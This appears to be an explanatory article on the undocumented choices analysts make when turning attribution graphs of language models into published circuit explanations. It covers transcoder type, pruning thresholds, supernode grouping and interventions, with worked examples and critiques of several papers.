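# Undocumented analyst choices in attribution graph analysis

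## How an attribution graph becomes a published explanation

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps by which a language model produced one output from one prompt. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced its current form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models at the time. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public code library and a web interface, hosted by the site Neuronpedia, where anyone can make such a graph for a small open model.

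The graph that the software computes for a ten-word sentence is far too big to read, so a person has to reduce it to the handful of boxes and arrows that appear in a paper. This involves analyst choices, which are decisions that the method leaves open and that a competent colleague might have made differently. Published work records only some of these choices, so a reader often cannot tell how much of an explanation comes from the model and how much from the person who drew the diagram.

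### The model and its replacement

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Attention layers move information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of a sentence. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information already at each position, separately from the other positions.

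Interpreting the individual neurons in MLP layers mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to reproduce the MLP outputs from different units called features. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and, when active, contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training penalises errors in the reproduction, as well as feature activity so that only a few features respond to any given token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

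Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives the replacement model, which is a fairly rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for testing, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of a set of test prompts. So when they study a particular prompt, they correct the copy. They add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error node, which nobody can interpret, and freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output, but it may still do so through different computations, so the researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses about the original model.

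### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature *s* and a target *t*, the edge weight is

*A*(s→t) = *a*(s) × *w*(s→t)

where *a*(s) is the activation of the source and *w*(s→t) is the linear weight between the two in the patched copy, added up over every direct route from one to the other. To take invented numbers, a Dallas feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature gives an edge of 2. If the other edges into the Texas feature add up to 1, its total input is 3, and it is active if 3 exceeds its threshold. Freezing the attention patterns is what makes this simple addition possible.

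The edges in an attribution graph include information that attention carried from one position to another, but the graph doesn't show why attention went there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output. It omits the interesting part, which is that the model located the name by the word before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns, so analysts now also have to choose whether to include them.

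### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Haiku does the same or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

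The first choice, the transcoder, comes before any graph exists. They used the 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The main alternative is a set of per-layer transcoders, whose features each contribute to only one layer. This choice can change how many steps an explanation has. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues got a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row from the per-layer version, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The shorter path is much easier to read, but they concede that if the original model really does pass the signal back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, the CLT graph leaves that out.

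The analyst next chooses the prompt and the target token. A graph describes a single run of the model, so a different prompt with the same answer gives a different graph. The target is the output from which the calculation works backwards, here "Austin". Other targets are possible. The public library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer* works back by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It can also work back from the difference between two tokens. A graph for "Austin" minus "Houston" would leave out whatever raises both tokens' scores equally, which may well include some of the Texas features.

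The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The program ranks the nodes by influence, meaning their estimated total effect on the output over all paths, and keeps the top ones up to a set share of the total. Ameisen and colleagues kept nodes accounting for about 80% of the influence, then edges accounting for about 98% of what remained. They call these thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep the graphs manageable without losing important paths. For the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged certain nodes of interest by hand before pruning so that the program would keep them.

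Often hundreds of nodes still remain, and the analyst begins to label them. To label a feature, the analyst reads passages where it is active, sometimes looks at the tokens it promotes, and writes a short description. The description usually leaves things out. For example, one feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas. "Texas" is a fair label for what it does in this prompt, but the legal content might matter more in another.

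The analyst then merges features with similar roles into supernodes. In the Haiku graph these include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", where "say" marks features that promote an output. Ameisen and colleagues call this process "somewhat subjective". They group features by the contexts that activate them, the outputs they promote or their connections, depending on which aspect matters for their claim. The claim therefore helps shape the groups, and the diagram made of those groups then serves as evidence for the claim. This isn't necessarily circular, since the edges between the features don't depend on the grouping, but the supernodes are not neutral data.

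Last, the analyst decides which boxes and arrows to show. In the published account, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, while the word "capital" activates the "say a capital" features. The two groups together push the output towards "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to the Austin ones, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both routes at once. An analyst who drew only the route through Texas would have a simpler diagram and a stronger-sounding claim, and every arrow would still be correct. The graph also contains a feature near the end of the model that pushes *against* "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper as an example of a common and poorly understood type.

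To test the diagram, the analyst intervenes on the original model by changing the activity of a group of features and measuring what happens downstream. The analyst also has to choose the layers at which to apply the change and its strength. Ameisen and colleagues describe their intervention strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc", and they typically tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

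### Stated, recoverable and lost choices

For each of these choices, the published text may state what was chosen and why. If it doesn't, the choice may still be recoverable from the settings in the released files, or it may be permanently lost.

Hanna and colleagues' paper has examples of all three. They repeated the Dallas analysis on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and included a link to their annotated graph. The web address stores the pruning threshold, the nodes the analyst pinned to the diagram, and the names and members of the groups.

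| Choice | Value for the Gemma graph | Where to find it | Reason in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | CLT with 2.5 million features | Text | None for this graph |
| Prompt | The Dallas sentence | Text | To reproduce the Haiku result |
| Target | Up to ten likeliest tokens, if they kept the default | Text | None |
| Pruning threshold | 0.6 | Link | None |
| Nodes and arrows shown | 26 pinned nodes and the arrows between them | Link | None |
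| Groups | Five, with 19 of the 26 nodes | Link | None |
| Labels | "Texas", "state", "capital" and two longer ones | Link | None |
| Intervention layers | 16 to 21 | Text | Late enough for all the changed features to have an effect |
| Intervention strength | Texas features × −4, California features × 10 | Text | None |

The choice of layers is a good example of a stated choice, because a reader who doubts the reason given can argue with it. Readers can recover the threshold of 0.6, which matters because the text never mentions it and the code example in the same paper uses 0.8 for nodes.

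The groups are only partly documented, since the link lists their members but not the analyst's reasons for choosing them. For instance, feature 15589 in layer 20 is active at two positions, on "Dallas" and on the final "is". The analyst put the first occurrence in the Texas group and left the second as a separate node in the same diagram. The analyst may have done this because the later intervention changes Texas features only at the "Dallas" position, but this is a guess, since the reason wasn't recorded.

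Even the prompt is less certain than the table makes it look. The text gives the sentence as above, but the title of the chart with the intervention results has "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph used the first wording, because the nodes for "capital" in its link come before those for "state". There is no similar way to check which wording the intervention used.

In the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. They don't list the other prompts, and their appendix doesn't give the rule they used to tag nodes to survive pruning. Because Haiku is proprietary, outsiders can't simply recompute the graph without the tags to see what drops out.

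### Why a reasonable choice needs a record

These choices may have been sound. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically and found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed, which is a good reason to group them by hand. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the results of their interventions, so they could not have regrouped the features to get the results they wanted. This does not show how often they changed the groups earlier, while they were making the diagram.

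A record of the analyst's choices matters because different reasonable choices can lead to different diagrams, and only one gets published. Without that record, readers can't try the alternatives and have to trust that the claim would hold under them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but boring, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. That decision is also sensible, but it leaves readers without a score that would show whether an omission was harmless.

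A specification is a complete set of choices, from the prompt to the intervention settings. A typical paper reports one specification, but there would be 2⁹, or 512, even if each of the nine rows in the table had only two defensible options.

Some evidence for the Dallas example comes from outside the original paper. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, published a graph for Gemma-2 2B, in addition to the one Hanna and colleagues made. They reworded the prompt to "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and again found Texas features on the way to "Austin", along with shortcut paths that bypassed them. This gives some support to the claim that such models find Texas before Austin. But the model, the transcoder, the prompt and the analysts had all changed since the Haiku study, so the agreement doesn't show which of those choices affect the diagram. If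 the two graphs had differed, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

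## What published papers and saved graphs record

The Dallas graph for Gemma comes from a single paper, so its gaps may not be typical. Anthropic's two papers from March 2025 are the obvious comparison, because the replications described below follow their procedure.

### Anthropic's two papers

The table covers the methods paper by Ameisen and colleagues, which mostly studies a small 18-layer model, and the Haiku paper by Lindsey and colleagues. The third column is based on the papers' own descriptions of the graphs and interactive diagrams they link to.

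| Choice | In the text | In the linked graphs and diagrams | Reasons and rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Type, size and training | Pairs of graphs from both types of transcoder, for the small model | Detailed comparison with per-layer transcoders and plain neurons |
| Prompt | Exact wording | Samples of the test and development prompts, for the small model | Occasional reasons; no list of the Haiku prompts that gave no insight |
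| Target | The output token | The output token | Occasional reasons |
| Pruning threshold | Default values | One acronym prompt at four thresholds | A general reason, none for individual graphs |
| Nodes tagged by hand | Only that it happened | The graph after tagging | To make the graphs easier to explore; no list or rule |
| Labels | Names of the boxes | Short labels, and passages that activate each feature | Rare |
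| Supernodes | Names of the boxes | The features in each box | General criteria, reasons for a few groups, failed attempts at automation |
| Boxes and arrows shown | The simplified diagram | The larger pruned graph | Reasons for a few omissions |
| Intervention layers | A general rule | Not part of a graph | The rule picks the largest effect |
| Intervention strength | Usually the factor | Not part of a graph | A general explanation |

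Published papers and saved graphs document the choice of transcoder most fully. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones and with plain neurons on several measures, and linked pairs of graphs for the same prompts so that readers could compare them. They also explained some of their prompts. For example, they put "calc:" in front of "36+59=" because the small model does sums much better with it. They kept it for Haiku, which doesn't need it, so that they could compare the two models.

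Papers record much less about the steps people do by hand than about those done by software. For most supernodes, they give the finished group and some general criteria, so the reader has to guess which criterion applied. Ameisen and colleagues do explain some of their groups. In the graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", they merged three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the first letter matters here and all three feed the same later nodes. Their "Michael Jordan" group is more debatable because one of its features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan, but they explain that they accept such mixed features if one of the meanings is relevant to the prompt.

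The papers also report a few omissions. For example, the full French graph for the opposite of "petit" includes a group of features that predict a word for size. Lindsey and colleagues left this group out of the simpler diagrams because its effect was weaker than the other groups'.

Ideas that the analysts tried and abandoned appear even less often. One appears in the study of rhyming couplets, where Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise, choosing the rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead they found features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the line began.

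Ameisen and colleagues admit to "numerous mistakes" in labelling addition features from example passages alone. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that tended to follow it, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Such errors are easy to catch in arithmetic, where the analysts could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Analysts can't make such a plot for a feature about refusals or Texas law, so similar mistakes there could easily be published.

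Ameisen and colleagues also published some failed graphs. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter in the list of options but didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that they didn't preregister their hypotheses (file them before the analysis) or run a blinded comparison. They say so where they claim that the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed in advance, a claim they call subjective. Readers therefore have no record of what the analysts expected before they opened a particular graph.

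### The missing score for simplified diagrams

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a whole graph leaves out. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced through features back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. On a sentence that ends with "telephone", a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while one from per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Both scores can also be calculated for pruned graphs by treating the removed nodes as errors.

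The simplified diagrams, which are what most people look at, have no score. The same calculation could presumably score them by counting every node outside the boxes as an error. Ameisen and colleagues did not do this because the diagrams leave out uninteresting features that the model needs. The graphs for sums, for example, contain features that register a maths problem and many others that, according to Lindsey and colleagues, just make the model more likely to output some number. The model needs both kinds to answer "95", so a diagram without them would score badly even if it described the arithmetic perfectly.

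This is a good argument against judging a diagram by its score, but a weaker one against publishing the score. A diagram can also score badly because it leaves out a rival mechanism, and a reader with neither the score nor a list of omissions has no sign that anything needs checking. The argument also relies on the analyst to decide what counts as boring, and by then the analyst usually has a mechanism in mind.

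Ameisen and colleagues suggest getting round this by taking a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features that appear in all of them. For sums, this should remove the general maths features and leave the ones that depend on the particular numbers. They left the idea for future work. They also didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were, and asked readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

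### What a saved graph keeps

How well readers can do that depends on which version of the interface they can open. In the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues describe the linked interface as the one their team uses. Ameisen and colleagues explain more precisely that the public version is simplified for inspecting graphs that already have labels, and that they removed several analysis tools from it. The internal version is a grid of tools that the analyst can rearrange, and it can show dozens or thousands of features at once.

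Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data "not particularly useful" without a good interface, so the tools affect what an analyst notices. Outsiders have fewer of these tools when they check the result. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that an experienced analyst can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, but the papers include no log of that work.

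The Haiku graphs differ from those in the methods paper in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues merged the error nodes of all layers into one per token, so a reader can see how much unexplained activity enters at a given token but not at which layer. They also arranged the nodes by the longest path from the prompt instead of by layer. They state both changes in an appendix.

A Neuronpedia link can save a graph's threshold, pinned nodes and groups, as the one for the Gemma graph does. Since Gemma and the transcoder are public, a reader can recompute the graph with circuit-tracer, move a node to another group, or try a different threshold. The software's part of the work is therefore easy to repeat, but the link includes only the final result of the analyst's part. It doesn't include the reasons for the groups, earlier versions of them, or the order in which the analyst explored the graph.

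Neuronpedia users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described their joint replications. The total doesn't show how many graphs users abandoned before publishing a better-looking one.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Researchers can learn what these choices do by analysing a case where the mechanism is already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Any number above 11 is a sensible continuation. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in the model together lower the probability of years before the starting year and raise that of later ones.

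The Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and computed a graph for the 1711 sentence. For each of the ten most likely outputs, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct effect, for a total of up to 160. They then ran about a hundred versions of the sentence with different starting years and plotted how each feature affected every possible end year.

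The features were relevant and often readable, but they looked messier than the 2023 neurons. Several promote large numbers whatever the starting year, so they would push towards 62 even after 1790. Another is active only for starting years between 6 and 14. One promotes *small* numbers, which is wrong for the task. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones. It also responds to the "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire's researchers interpreted it as a general feature for opposites.

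They had to make several choices of their own, and they state most of them. They used a simpler activation function than Anthropic's, skipped supernodes, and looked only at features on the last token to compare them with the earlier neurons. They wrote their own pruning code but don't give the threshold in the text. They discuss nine features, which they picked by hand for having "particularly clear or interesting interpretations". To their credit, they included the one that works against the task. They rank one feature 14th out of 137 and another 6th out of 146 without explaining why the totals differ. The two totals may belong to different outputs.

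A feature's label can depend on which evidence the analyst trusts. The feature with the strongest effect on the output "18" tends to be active just before the largest year in a passage, which suggests that it compares years. But in the plots it favours end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, which is evidence against that reading. The Goodfire researchers point out the conflict and can't explain it. An analyst who had looked at only one of these pieces of evidence would have labelled the feature confidently.

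The two studies differ too much to treat the 2023 result as correct and Goodfire's messier one as an error. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied neurons and combined statistics from many prompts, while Goodfire's researchers studied transcoder features that they selected with one prompt. Goodfire's researchers suspect that using more prompts would remove some distracting features, and they warn that the method behind the plots was designed for ordinary transformers and may not suit transcoders. They ran no interventions to narrow down the cause, so even with a known mechanism it isn't clear which choice made the picture messier.

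### The joint replications

The joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues covers this study and several others. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, so they weren't independent of the original team, but they wrote separate code. A group in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, EleutherAI released its own library, and Goodfire built an internal version.

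Many of the original findings reportedly held up in small open models, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. In Llama-3.2 1B, for example, Hanna and Mueller studied the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". "The file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". They found features that mark where a clause ends or which word is its subject, and changing their activity changed how the model continued the sentence.

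Other results are harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with dedicated features for "-ent". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues don't know whether the model works this way or whether the transcoder has split one rhyming feature into several. Addition raises the same doubt. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show lookup tables for combinations of digits. Even a perfect record of the labels and groups wouldn't resolve this doubt, because it comes from the choice of transcoder, which is made before there are any features to label.

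The replicators tested the choice of transcoder most thoroughly. On GPT-2, they compared architectures and activation functions by replacement score over 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse, and three activation functions worked reasonably well. They also found that the transcoder should activate roughly five to ten times more features than the analyst wants in the final graph, and that pruning should remove the rest. The best pruning threshold therefore depends on how many features the transcoder activates, so reporting only one of these two settings is less informative than it seems.

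The next table covers three later graphs, using the same list of choices. This sample is too small to be a survey, and the people involved partly overlap.

| Choice | Hanna and colleagues, Dallas | Goodfire, greater-than | Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Stated | Stated, with training data | Not given beside the graph |
| Prompt | Stated, with a reason | Stated, with a reason for the task | Stated |
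| Pruning threshold | In the link only | Not in the text | Not given beside the graph |
| Groups | In the link, without reasons | No supernodes; loose categories by "perceived function" | Two named in the text |
| Features shown | In the link, without reasons | Picked by hand for clarity or interest | No reasons beside the graph |
| Interventions | Layers and strength stated | None | None beside the graph |

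All three give the prompt, but none gives the pruning threshold in the text accompanying the graph. Only Goodfire's researchers explain how they picked the features they show, and they say they chose the clear and interesting ones.

### In defence of exploratory work

There is a serious argument that undocumented analyst choices matter less than they appear to. Olah and Jermyn made the general case in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, which Anthropic published in March 2024, a year before the two circuit papers they also worked on. They note that interpretability is a young field whose basic ideas are still disputed, including whether it makes sense to think of models in terms of features. Researchers in a young field can measure carefully and still measure the wrong thing because, unlike researchers in a mature field, they don't yet know which few hypotheses a measurement needs to distinguish.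 Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team, a training method that looked promising on summary statistics until someone inspected the features it produced.

For qualitative work they propose a different standard, the "signal of structure", which is a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope would be convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and reported none of them.

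By this standard, an unrecorded search does little to weaken a claim that something exists. Lindsey and colleagues mostly make this kind of claim in the Haiku paper, where they call their case studies existence proofs. If Haiku does activate Texas features on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin", and replacing them with California features changes the answer to "Sacramento", it hardly matters how many other prompts they tried. Readers who distrust a group of features can open the diagram and read the passages behind each one, which is much closer access to the raw material than most fields allow.

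The defence works well for the claim that a step exists but less well for the diagram as a whole, because Olah and Jermyn require that the structure not come from somewhere else. Their example is saliency maps, images meant to show which parts of a picture a network relies on. Some of these look richly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original picture. Similarly, a neat chain of five boxes in a supernode diagram comes partly from the person who drew it. The tidiness of a diagram is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism is tidy, even if every feature in it is real. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" in qualitative research.

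A reader who opens the saved graph can find some problems, such as a feature with a bad label or an influential node that belongs to no box. But suppose that one analyst groups the nodes of the Dallas graph once and saves the result. Another tries ten groupings, discards nine in which the Texas step looks muddled, and saves a tenth that happens to match the first analyst's. The two saved graphs would be identical, but the first would be better evidence that the Texas step stands out, because the second analyst kept regrouping the nodes until it did.

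## Experiments that change the pruning threshold

The pruning threshold is easier to vary than the groups, because a program does the pruning. Anyone with the raw graph can prune it again at another threshold without rerunning the model. Several researchers have tried this, but they mostly compared the sizes of the pruned graphs and how much influence each one kept, and didn't check whether an analyst would draw the same diagram each time.

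### How the program ranks nodes

The method of Ameisen and colleagues first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value. It then divides each weight by the total weight of all edges entering the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Each entry in the resulting matrix *A* is the share of a target's input that comes directly from one source.

*A* only covers direct effects. Multiplying it by itself gives the effects along two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

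*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its entry in *B* for the output token. If the graph has several output tokens, the program averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

In an invented graph, the output gets 3 from a Texas feature, 1 from a Dallas feature and −1 from a feature that opposes the answer. The Texas feature gets 3 from the Dallas feature and 1 from an error node.

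| Node | Direct share of the output's input | Share through Texas | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas feature | 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Texas feature | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| Opposing feature | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| Error node | – | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Dallas feature ranks first even though its direct edge to the output is only a third as strong as the Texas feature's. The influences add up to 1.6 rather than 1 because the path from Dallas through Texas counts once for each of the two nodes. Nodes with 80% of the total influence therefore don't necessarily explain 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as percentages only "very roughly speaking".

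The opposing feature gets the same score as an equally strong supporting one would. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. The opposing feature would then have no influence and would drop out at any threshold below 1. An analyst who made this choice could easily miss features like the one in Haiku that pushes against "Austin".

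Some evidence favors pruning by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. This supports keeping the nodes with the most influence, but it doesn't establish where to set the threshold.

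### Where the program stops

Suppose six nodes have 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 of the total influence. The running totals are 0.40, 0.65, 0.77, 0.87, 0.95 and 1.00. The published pseudocode keeps nodes as long as the running total doesn't exceed the threshold, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three nodes and 0.9 keeps four. The fourth node has a tenth of the total influence but appears only in the 0.9 graph. If it were the only Texas feature, only that graph would have a Texas step.

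The stopping rule can also vary. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which adapts the method to image generators, keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches *at least* 80%. At a threshold of 0.8, this rule would keep four of the six nodes. The two rules differ by only one node, which matters in a toy example but rarely in a graph with hundreds.

The program then prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It recalculates the shares and influences without the removed nodes, then scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a second threshold. With the default thresholds of about 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

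Other people use slightly different settings. Hanna and colleagues' example code for circuit-tracer uses 0.8 for nodes but 0.95 for edges. Their viewer also lets analysts filter the graph further while looking at it, so an analyst can view one graph at many thresholds in a few minutes. The saved link contains only the last threshold.

Some nodes never reach the pruning step. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph from the output and stop at a target number of nodes. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 backward passes (calculations of what feeds into a feature) per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 processor, and ignore edges weaker than 0.001. Raising the pruning threshold afterwards can't bring back anything the program never computed, so a reader who wants to try other thresholds needs to know these limits too.

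### Completeness at four thresholds

The completeness score can also show how much a pruned graph leaves out. It is the average explained fraction of each node's input (the part that doesn't come from errors), weighted by the node's influence on the output, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also describes it:

completeness = Σ influence(*t*) × explained fraction(*t*) / Σ influence(*t*)

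In the invented graph above, only the output and the Texas feature have inputs. All of the output's input comes from features, as does 0.75 of the Texas feature's input. If the output has a weight of 1, completeness is (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6, or about 0.91. Removed nodes count as errors, so pruning the opposing feature would leave 0.8 of the output's input explained and lower completeness to about 0.78.

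Ameisen and colleagues published one graph at four pruning thresholds. The graph shows the model completing the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group" with "SG". They give only one threshold for each version, presumably the node threshold.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

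Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12. This would be expected if a graph has a few strong nodes and a long tail of weak ones. No threshold is the obvious choice, though. An analyst who wants to read every feature carefully might reasonably choose 0.7, while one worried about missing a second mechanism might choose 0.9 and have five times as many nodes to read. The Gemma graph for Dallas used 0.6, which is lower than any threshold in this table.

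As with a simplified diagram, the score doesn't show whether the missing part is uninteresting or an alternative route to the answer. For the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues link to the four graphs so readers can get a sense of how they differ, but they don't compare the explanations an analyst would draw from them.

Scores with the same name also may not be comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a version on Neuronpedia that counts only input from grouped features as explained. This version can score a simplified diagram, which Ameisen and colleagues chose not to do, but a 0.70 on it means something different from a 0.70 in the table. The paper's automated pipeline also uses its own influence threshold, 0.95 by default, to select the features it groups.

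### One threshold, different amounts of pruning

Readers can't tell from the threshold alone how drastic the pruning was. Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture over several steps and processes the image and the prompt in two separate streams. Each of their graphs explains the activity of one internal feature instead of an output token. They made 51 graphs for features in the image stream and 35 for features in the text stream, all with the same 80% rule.

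After Mazur and colleagues merged the copies of each feature at different positions, but before pruning, the two kinds of graph were about the same size, with medians of 900 and 1,010 nodes. After pruning, the image graphs had a median of 310 nodes and the text graphs 493. Mazur and colleagues explain that a few features have most of the influence in the image stream, so the program needs few nodes to reach 80%. More features share the influence in the text stream, so the program has to keep more nodes. The median number of edges differed even more, at about 16,000 for the image graphs and 61,000 for the text graphs.

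They also made two choices that Ameisen and colleagues didn't face. They applied the threshold to each stream separately, because a single ranking could remove whole layers that take part in the mechanism from one stream. They never pruned error nodes, so the counts above include them. Both decisions seem sensible, but as a result "80%" refers to a different rule in each paper.

Pruning increased the average discrepancy between the total input in each graph and the input that the target feature actually received, from 7.9% to 12.4% for image targets and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text targets. On some graphs the discrepancy fell, but only because the removed edges happened to offset others that were already missing, so the decrease wasn't an improvement. The experiment tested only one threshold, so the results show how unevenly that rule works but not how the explanations would change under another.

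*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead keeps a fixed number of features per token, the 10, 25 or 100 most influential, for nine public transcoders. It measures what share of the features in a graph closely match a single neuron of the original model. In the last third of the layers, this share stayed roughly the same at all three settings. So some findings hold up well when the pruning changes, at least if they are about the average makeup of many graphs. A stable average is much less reassuring for claims about mechanisms, which usually depend on a few particular features.

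### Combining several thresholds

Instead of choosing one threshold, an analyst could use several and trust whatever survives all of them. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes this for attribution graphs and tests it on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, using short prompts such as "The capital of France is". The method prunes one raw graph under several settings and gives each edge a stability score:

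*s*(*e*) = (number of settings that keep edge *e*) / (number of settings)

An edge that survives under two of three settings has a stability of 2/3. Edges with a stability of 1 form the "consensus" graph, which Parekh recommends as the default explanation. The paper compares graphs by the influence they retain, which is the share of total influence that still reaches the output when only their edges remain.

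The main experiment uses three settings. For one prompt, the results were as follows.

| Node and edge thresholds | Edges | Influence retained | Stability of the edges that this setting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 | 1/3 |

Parekh's main result is a consensus graph with 625 edges, about 40 times fewer than the 25,478 that appear under at least one setting. It retains 0.78 of the influence instead of 0.93. The three graphs are nested, meaning that each contains all of the smaller ones, so the edges that appear under every setting are the edges of the smallest graph, which comes from the first setting. An analyst could have got the same result by pruning once at 0.6 and 0.95.

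The paper sometimes confuses strict and loose settings. A lower threshold keeps fewer nodes, so 0.6 and 0.95 is the strictest of the three settings. The caption of the results table describes it that way, but the table itself calls it "loose". The mix-up affects a test in which Parekh leaves out one setting at a time. Without 0.6 and 0.95, the consensus grows to 6,917 edges, while leaving out either of the others changes nothing. The strictest setting therefore determines the consensus completely, although Parekh concludes that no single strict setting drives it.

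Nesting also undermines two of the comparisons that Parekh uses to support the method. The first checks that the consensus retains at least as much influence as the worst individual setting. The consensus passed on all 20 prompts, but it can't fail when it is one of the individual graphs. The second compares the consensus with the 625 most influential edges from the largest graph. The consensus retains more of the influence (0.78 against 0.73), but ordinary pruning at 0.6 and 0.95 also retains 0.78. An analyst who cares most about retaining influence would do better with either of the looser settings.

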